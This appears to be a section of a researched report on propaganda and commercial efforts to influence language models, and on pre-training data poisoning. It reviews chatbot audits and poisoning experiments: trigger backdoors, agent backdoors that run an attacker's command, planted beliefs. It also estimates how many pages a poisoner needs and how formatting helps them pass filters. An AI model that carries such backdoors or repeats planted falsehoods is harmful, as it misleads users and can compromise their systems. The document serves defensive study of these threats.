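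Those articles had already passed FineWeb's filters. Many are routine news, and their publishers mostly wrote them for people, but a model trained on them still learns a government's choice of subjects and wording. Some evidence of an effect comes from a study in Nature, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found similar patterns for other countries with little media freedom and attributed the difference to government control of the media.

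Some developers remove known propaganda domains from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), about a model designed to treat languages more equally, reports that its developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, and filtered the remaining Russian data by topic. Excluding a known domain is simple, and it happens before training, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

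A domain blocklist misses claims that have spread to sites that aren't on it. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders had labelled by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites carry such material too. The best language model tested did better using the pages' text, with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no missed pages and no false alarms. Conventional classifiers reached only about 0.5. Smaller language models often classified pages about a narrative as endorsing it. The study used search results, but anyone relying on a blocklist to filter training data would face the same problem.

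### NewsGuard's audit and its critics

The most widely quoted evidence that the network works is *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, 2025). NewsGuard's analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They gave each chatbot three prompts per claim, of which one was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

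A third of those prompts were written as if by a malicious user, and NewsGuard does not report their results separately. But chatbots also repeated false claims in response to ordinary questions. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten accepted the premise, although Ukraine never banned Donald Trump's social network, which had not been available there.

The 33% figure also doesn't show where the chatbots got the claims. The network copies everything it publishes, so the same claims were available from RT, Telegram and elsewhere. Only 56 answers (12%) linked directly to the network's articles, which shows that the chatbots retrieved those articles when answering. Four chatbots repeated a story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and one of them cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March,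 so the chatbots are unlikely to have learned the story in training. Two of the ten chatbots cite no sources, so their answers could have come from either retrieval or training.

When Alyukov and colleagues ran their test the following month, only 5% of answers supported a false claim. Their result was much closer to NewsGuard's on how often answers linked to the network (8% compared with 12%), so much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions and the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues used no prompts that posed as a propagandist. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting some answers as supporting a false claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules do count an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a caveat.

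The results also varied greatly between chatbots. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, while Google's Gemini most often supported false claims, in 13.5% of its answers. In four of the 34 answers with Pravda links, the links were used to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the network as one side of conflicting reports, and only one described the site as a source of disinformation.

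Alyukov and colleagues argue that grooming should have produced links in response to all kinds of questions, but 14 of the 34 links came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from questions the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. Their three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They also doubt that the network targets data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets cover the subject.

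Their critics accept the pattern but interpret it differently. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that the two audits are compatible, because propaganda works best on obscure subjects until somebody debunks it. Lawfare, a national security publication, says propagandists exploit data voids. An operator who publishes everything will fill some voids without looking for them, so the network could benefit from them even if Alyukov and colleagues are right about its methods.

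Data voids can also close. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked ChatGPT and Copilot NewsGuard's questions about Truth Social and the effigy. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two questions are weak evidence, but by then fact-checks existed for the chatbots to find.

### Later tests of retrieval

NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

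NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines, which earlier audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant result on the first page simply repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often. Bing's mostly did not debunk the claims, but Google's did well. Chatbots cited state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so much of the problem seems to come from what is on the web.

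The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports results that look much more alarming, but it tested models only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of them. The figure is therefore a failure rate inside data voids and doesn't measure how often people ask such questions.

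GDI also defined repetition broadly. It counted an answer in which Claude, asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it could find no independent confirmation. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral's answers ranged from a flat "yes" to a statement that no evidence supported the claim.

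| Audit | Answers | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 15 claims, with a third of prompts seeking misinformation | 33.6% repeated the claim; 12% linked to the network |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 13 questions, both broad and obscure | 5% supported the claim; 8% linked to the network |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 | 15 recent claims, neutral and leading questions | About 75% debunked the claim |
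| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Data voids only | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

All four audits tested chatbots that could search the web, and none repeated its questions with search switched off, so they are evidence about retrieval. A few answers may have drawn on training alone, because the chatbots in the Harvard study decided when to search, according to its *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025). The published totals don't show which answers those were.

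GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so a count of links would miss some of the sources it used. GDI also tried blocking 191 sites. Those sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one answer with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The test was small, but the result is consistent with the same claims being available from sites that were not blocked.

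Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims once the articles enter its training data, NPR reported. If accurate articles on a narrow subject can change a model's answers, false ones probably can too, at least where no fact-check counters them.

### What propagandists have said they want

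John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials at a round table there on 27 January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", NewsGuard reported. He complained that existing models had learned from Western media and wanted models trained "from the Russian perspective", so he was talking about training as well as search results.

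Researchers link Dougan to CopyCop, a group of fake news sites whose articles Portal Kombat has amplified, but he is not known to run the Pravda network. Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop had begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Dougan's remarks show that at least one experienced propagandist was recommending the idea to officials, but he was also advertising his own work.

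More detailed plans come from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg article, described 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. European officials and researchers believed the files were genuine. Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the agency's screenshots had existed, and almost all had the same Russian internet address.

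According to a planning document dated 15 January, a project aimed at Germany had created 200,000 web pages. Each month, the agency planned to edit 100 articles for search engines and "train" six AI platforms with edited articles. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, based on the same leak, describes the 200,000 pages as still to come. It also gives different monthly targets of 500 articles edited by hand and 200 optimised for search. The planning document doesn't name the sites, so outsiders cannot check whether the pages exist.

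Under either set of targets, people would edit only a small part of the site. At 500 articles a month, they would edit 6,000 in a year, or 3% of the total. The unedited articles would mainly make the site look like a real reference work. If all 200,000 pages were on one new domain, Common Crawl's crawler would consider at most 1,000 of their addresses.

The word "train" is ambiguous. Outsiders cannot schedule a developer's pre-training, so a target of training six platforms a month may refer to something like pasting articles into chatbots or checking whether chatbots cite them. Staff may also use the word loosely when reporting to a client. The plan is strong evidence that the agency wanted to influence AI systems, but much weaker evidence that it knew how to get text into a training corpus.

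A proposal for Armenia describes the method more clearly. The agency would copy Wikipedia, optimise the copy for search engines, see which pages attracted the most readers, and insert its own claims there. It hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so its intended audience included people. Baker and Bengani found three such sites, registered in January 2026. One had copied a Wikipedia page about the Armenian diaspora but left out the references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The hosting company suspended the sites on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election, which the prime minister won despite the campaign against him.

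Altered copies of Wikipedia should pass a quality classifier that uses Wikipedia as its model of good text, because of their style. But duplicate removal may discard a page with only a few changed sentences. Many corpora also include Wikipedia itself, so the training data would usually contain the original text that contradicts the copy.

Getting text into the real Wikipedia would avoid these obstacles. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to the Pravda network and found articles that cited it as a source (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Such a citation can carry a claim into one of the most trusted parts of a training corpus, although Wikipedia's editors can remove it before the next copy of the site is made.

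Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that she worried most about smaller languages, because AI companies may have too few specialists who can recognise manipulative sources in those languages. The high share of state media in Uyghur web data supports her concern.

### Paid press releases

Companies also want models to repeat their messages, and some of their text has demonstrably reached Common Crawl. Glassbridge's Chinese PR firms distribute state media content under other names, but their sites also carry advertisers' paid press releases. Common Crawl can read these releases because, unlike the firms' own articles, they are in the page's code and don't need JavaScript to load.

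When DFRLab gave Llama the name of a company from one of these announcements, the model reliably supplied the company's phone number and web address. DFRLab also got Llama to reproduce the Chinese television channel's press release about its Iraq War documentary. These are among the clearest published examples of a model memorizing paid text. Glassbridge's sites may not have been the source, because press release services send the same text to many websites. The documentary's release was also on PR Newswire.

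A model can easily be taught an obscure company's phone number, because few pages mention the company and those that do usually agree on the number. Getting a model to rate the company's product above its rivals' would be harder, because customers, reviewers and competitors also write about how the products compare. DFRLab's test therefore supports the modest commercial claim that paid releases can teach a model facts about a little-known firm.

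Nothing suggests that these advertisers were thinking about language models in 2023. Since then, businesses have begun selling influence over chatbots' answers, much as SEO firms sell search rankings, and the two large French publishers that Manach described are part of this trade. The American Sunlight Project distinguishes it from LLM grooming by intent, since a business can make its pages more visible without spreading anything false, but a filtering pipeline cannot sort pages by intent.

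### Partisan local news in the United States

American political groups run websites that look like local newspapers. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit in Politico Magazine of how seven chatbots used such sites when answering election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the Politico article's statement that voters were receiving partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

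This was another test of retrieval. It counted citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly. The missing labels are still a problem because readers who would discount a party's leaflet won't do so if they mistake it for a newspaper. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells reliability labels for news sources.

Data voids arise naturally in local elections. If a newspaper has closed or put its coverage behind a paywall, a partisan site may be the only free source on a candidate for the state legislature. Such a site is cheap to set up; Brewster's site about Ohio politics cost $105.

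Publishers' decisions to block AI crawlers may favour partisan text as much as anything partisans publish. Dewey Square Group, a US public affairs firm, checked which of 153 American news and political outlets blocked 27 AI crawlers. Centre-left outlets and those rated highly for factual accuracy had the strictest blocks, according to KBEW 98 Country's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk*, a copy of the firm's press release. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes the same point about foreign state media in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026). Articles from Qatari, Russian, Turkish and Chinese outlets are free to collect, while leading newspapers in democracies often charge readers or block AI crawlers.

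If reliable sites block AI crawlers more often than partisan sites do, the partisan share of a training corpus grows even when no one publishes more. Suppose 90 reliable pages and 10 partisan ones cover an election, so the partisan share is 10%. If two thirds of the reliable pages block crawlers, 30 remain, and the partisan share rises to 25%.

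## What the industry's volumes imply for deliberate poisoning

Nobody has yet shown that a publishing network changed a language model by deliberately getting text into its training data. Whether a network of Pravda's size could do it depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model, and how many pages the network would have to publish for that many to get through crawling and filtering. Researchers have estimated both numbers, though mostly for small models and public pipelines.

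### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment with a very simple backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, then produces gibberish.

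The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100.

Larger models are usually trained on more text, and the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the corpus, which would have meant that most people could not poison the largest models.

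A likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not counteract the poison. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), did test this by fine-tuning poisoned models into chatbots. A gibberish backdoor persisted when poison made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, but a backdoor meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests did not persist even at 0.1%.

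### Harder behaviours need more documents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor more useful to a criminal, meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's program when it met a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. They poisoned the pre-training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that issue commands on a user's computer.

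For each test request, the researchers sampled 32 answers and counted the request as a success if at least one answer contained the malicious command. The table shows success rates after all the later training, with each model's size in brackets.

| Poisoned documents | Rare string | File path |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% (0.6B, 1.7B) | 0.0% (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B) |
| 2,500 | 0.1% (0.6B), 1.4% (4B) | 0.0% (0.6B, 1.7B) |
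| 50,000 | 0.6% (0.6B), 20.8% (1.7B), 0.8% (4B) | Not tested |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% (0.6B), 4.0% (1.7B), 10.5% (4B) | 13.1% (0.6B), 51.9% (1.7B), 92.7% (4B) |

The last row corresponds to 0.1% of the training tokens and averages three runs for each model. The other results come from single runs and are noisy, which may be why 50,000 documents did better than half a million in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Counting 32 answers also makes the attack look more effective. The best result was 92.7% by that count, but the success rate per answer was 50.9%.

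The 250 documents failed in all five runs, perhaps partly because they were short. They averaged about 200 tokens, compared with about 1,680 for those of Souly and colleagues. But 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones, and they never achieved more than 1.4%. The harder behaviour and the later training probably account for most of the difference.

Other findings are less reassuring. At 0.1% the attack worked better on larger models, so poisoning a model much larger than 4 billion parameters might take fewer documents than the table suggests. Documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise more easily. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

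### Changing what a model believes

A supplement maker who wants a chatbot to praise its pills cannot use a secret trigger, because customers will ask ordinary questions. The planted pages must compete with all the other pages about the pills in the training data. If there are 20 others, 250 planted pages would make up 93% of the total, but if there are 100,000, they would make up only 0.25%. The number of documents needed to plant a belief therefore depends on how much else has been written about the subject, and no single figure like 250 can apply to every claim.

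Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested how well such preferences last. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short statements that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model without a preference would score about 50%.

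Next came instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning that uses examples of requests and good answers. It contained no poison.

| Poison as a share of training tokens | 65M, before tuning | 65M, after | 1.3B, before tuning | 1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

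Before tuning, the largest model was more sensitive to small amounts of poison than the smallest one, but after tuning it retained much less of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference and the largest about 14%. The 2 or 3 points that remained in the largest model may be partly noise, because there were only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies.

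These results come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, which made the text more like an ordinary web page, the preference in the largest model disappeared after tuning (the poisoned model scored 0.3 points below the clean one). The content-farm articles most likely to go unnoticed may therefore also be the ones whose effect tuning removes most easily.

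A rate of 0.001% also means many documents. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 statements at roughly 50 tokens each. After tuning, these statements moved the model's preference by 2.3 points.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues had more success with false beliefs, which persisted through two stages of later training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. One of their 7-billion-parameter models generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The two experiments differed in their models, training data and tuning, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. Extrapolating from small models is also risky. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which studied how random corruption harms a model's general performance, found that the damage depended on training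 length as well as model size.

An attacker may need less poisoned text to affect a model's answers on a narrow subject. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and others in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

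Experiments with much more concentrated false text show what a model can absorb. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 generated documents supporting one false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then treated 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the usual temperature for baking cakes, even when asked to write software for an oven. Models generally stuck to plausible falsehoods when another model argued against them, but often abandoned obvious ones, such as a wrong law of gravity, under questioning.

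Fewer documents worked less reliably. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that the belief rate rose from 8% with one document per false fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

A model that repeats a falsehood may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The models then answered yes-or-no questions in a game that picked a city from their answers. The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

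The same researchers trained a model on Facebook posts that exaggerated arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 questions did not mention arson. The model often repeated the false story without the inflated number of arrests, so a fact-checker who looked only for that number would have missed it. But the posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a share that no outside publisher could realistically reach in a full web corpus.

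*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested an even higher dose. When at least half of the items in continued training were false, more than 55% of the model's answers changed from correct to false. This result is relevant to a developer who updates a model on a small, badly chosen collection, but it is little evidence of what a few pages among billions would do.

### From planted comments to a finished corpus

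Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text added to other people's websites would reach a training corpus. They studied comment sections, which spammers have filled with links for years. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted comments into copies of archived pages and tested the posting step on their own installations.

The estimate multiplies three chances:

inclusion probability = page has comments × comment survives text extraction × page survives filtering

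= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl's archive. For the second, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words and checked whether they appeared in the extracted text. The third comes from the pipeline for Dolma 3, a public corpus. Its rules about a page's form kept 28.8% of the pages, its language filter kept 40.4% of those, and its quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. (The introduction to the study gives the inclusion probability as 0.15%, slightly above the product of these figures.)

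To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, a spammer would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the spammer would post only about 6,300 comments.

The true number could be considerably higher. The researchers found that fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account. If the spammer could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to around 820,000. Many sites also have moderators or spam filters that the researchers could not see in the archived pages. The estimate also does not account for whether the crawler would return after the spammer posts the comment, because the sample included only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched.

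Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, where it makes up 0.067% of documents. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit for someone who tries every page in the crawl, and it is a poor guide to what a single spammer could achieve.

Automated advertising would not work for a poisoner, because the ads that pay for content farms contribute almost nothing to training data. The researchers found more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages but no text advertisements, because the ads load only when a browser opens the page. When the pages were run in a browser, most ads appeared in separate frames that text extraction does not read.

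### How many pages a publisher would need

A publisher with its own sites doesn't need anyone's permission to post, but has to get the pages crawled. The calculation becomes

pages needed = target ÷ (share crawled × survival rate)

Suppose the crawler fetches 10% of the pages and 8.7% of those survive filtering. To get 250 documents into the training data, the publisher needs 250 ÷ (0.10 × 0.087), or about 29,000 pages. If the crawler fetches only 1%, the publisher needs about 290,000. The table repeats the calculation for the larger numbers of documents in the experiments with agents.

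| Documents wanted in the corpus | Pages needed if 10% are crawled | Pages needed if 1% are crawled |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 2,500 | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| 50,000 | 5.7 million | 57 million |
| 500,000 | 57 million | 570 million |

Several assumptions lie behind these numbers:

- **Crawling.** The shares of 10% and 1% are guesses. The nearest real figure is for the Pravda network, whose 40,000 or so archived English pages equal roughly 1% of one year's estimated output. Counting other languages would raise that share, and counting the network's other years would lower it.
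- **Filtering.** The rate of 8.7% is the one Zhang and colleagues found for FineWeb's pipeline and ordinary crawled pages in all languages. At the rate for English pages, about a third, 250 documents would need only 7,500 or 75,000 pages. With the strict DCLM pipeline, which kept 0.2%, they would need 1.25 million or 12.5 million, though that rate is much less certain.
- **Originality.** Every page must differ enough from the others to escape duplicate removal while still teaching the same thing.
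- **Use of the corpus.** The developer trains on all of it. Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, which had 15 trillion at its first release. A page in the full corpus would have had less than a 1% chance of being in their training text.
- **Independence.** The crawler and the filters treat each page separately.

The last assumption matters because 250 is only an average. If the pages were independent, the publisher would fall short of 250 about half the time, and 10% more pages would raise the chance of reaching it above 90%. But pages on one site tend to be included or excluded together. In the extreme case, where a crawler takes all of a site or none of it, 29,000 pages would still average 250 documents, but with a 10% chance of about 2,500 and a 90% chance of none.

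Known publishers have produced pages on this scale. The next table uses the daily outputs given in earlier sections.

| Publisher | Pages a day | Time for 29,000 pages | Time for 290,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network (estimate) | 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month |
| Demand Media, 2009 | 4,000 | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| One invented French journalist | 500 | 2 months | 19 months |

The operator of the egg website and its 17 sister sites had already published more than 290,000 posts. The Social Design Agency's 200,000-page project for Germany falls between the two targets.

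However, none of these publishers used every page to plant the same behaviour. Pravda's articles cover every subject that Russian state media discuss, and 250 articles on different subjects would not teach a model to give one particular response to one trigger. The network's volume shows that someone could publish enough pages to do this, but not that its existing pages would.

Even Pravda, at 3.6 million articles a year, would need about 19 months to reach the target of 5.7 million pages and 16 years to reach 57 million. A modest content farm could publish enough pages for a simple backdoor if the assumptions hold, but the only agent backdoor that worked reliably would have required more pages than any network described so far has published.

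### What a poisoner shares with a content farm

The comparison with content farms holds best for cost. At one cent a page, 29,000 pages cost $290 and 290,000 cost $2,900, excluding domains and hosting. According to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite, somebody could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for about $60 by buying expired domains that the collections still pointed to.

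Low-value pages also keep getting into crawls, from the link farms of 2017 to the Pravda network. Zhang and colleagues found poisoned or meaningless text from three websites in Common Crawl's archive, and each site appeared in at least two monthly crawls. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 documents of meaningless text from two other sites run by the developer of Iocaine. None of the Iocaine pages in the researchers' sample passed FineWeb's filters, so repeated crawling is good evidence that such pages can get into the archive but weak evidence that models are trained on them.

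A poisoner can therefore borrow the cheapest parts of the trade. Whether the rest of the comparison holds is more doubtful, for several reasons.

### Weak links and repeated text

Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from sites with few links, so most of a large new site would be left out of the archive. The limits are a smaller obstacle for someone who wants to get only 250 documents into the archive, because the crawler takes a few pages from each of many obscure domains.

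Duplicate removal is a more serious obstacle to the old methods of content farming, which relied heavily on copying. It removed most of the output that Zhang and colleagues traced to a blogger's crawler trap, where 179 archived pages contained 55 different texts. But it removed only 16 of the 525 pages from the two other tools, which generate new text for each address, as a content farm can with a language model.

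Removing repeated text could still weaken attempts to change a model's beliefs. Graf and colleagues used 40 statements for each pair of companies and repeated them to reach the chosen poisoning rate. At 0.001% of the largest model's training tokens, each statement would appear about 260 times. A filter that compares whole documents would miss comments repeated on different pages, but one that removes repeated passages could catch many of them. The training results may therefore depend on more repetition than a careful developer would let through.

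### Missing feedback

A poisoner lacks the quick feedback that lets spammers improve by trial and error, but anyone can test a page against the public pipelines before publishing it. Testing helps more when the poisoner controls more of the page. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using the filters' results, but survival did not improve significantly. The rest of the page probably determines whether most comments survive. A publisher who owns the whole page can change more of it to pass the filters. When Zhang and colleagues tested generated pages of meaningless text on FineWeb's filters, the share that passed ranged from 0% to 91.9% depending on formatting alone.

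A poisoner whose text passes a filter still doesn't know how it will affect a model, and can test that only by training one. A well-funded group can afford to train a small model, but the experiments with beliefs show that an effect in a small model may not predict what remains in a larger one after tuning.

### Private pipelines

All the survival rates come from public pipelines, and the private pipelines behind the most widely used models may be stricter. The gambling slogans in GPT-4o's vocabulary and the press releases that Llama memorised show that promotional text gets into private datasets too, but they do not provide a survival rate.

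Some developers also have language models rewrite web pages in better prose before training, which could defeat simple backdoors. Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text survives this step. A gibberish attack similar to the one with 250 documents survived in 1.2% of cases. If the developer trained only on the rewritten versions, only about 3 of 250 poisoned documents would still carry the attack, and a publisher would need some 2.4 million pages instead of 29,000 to compensate. Favourable claims about a company survived in 65.3% of cases, since a faithful rewrite keeps a page's meaning. Rewriting therefore protects well against strange text but poorly against false statements in ordinary language.

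### Later training

Search spam works as soon as a page ranks, but poison has to survive whatever the developer does to the model afterwards. Instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference from Graf and colleagues' largest model, and training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Commercial chatbots go through far more training after pre-training than any of these experimental models did. Many developers also add a stage of training on mostly high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

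However, later training does not remove everything. The backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter agent was slightly stronger after the final training stage than after the first, at 92.7% compared with 92.0%. Clean examples taught the agent how to use a computer but contained nothing that would make it unlearn a rule about one kind of file path. Later training is more likely to weaken a preference between Boeing and Airbus, because ordinary training text discusses both companies.

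Model size also seems to affect the two kinds of poison in opposite ways. The agent backdoor became stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, while the planted preference faded more after tuning as models grew from 65 million to 1.3 billion. Nobody has published a test of either trend in a model the size of a leading chatbot.
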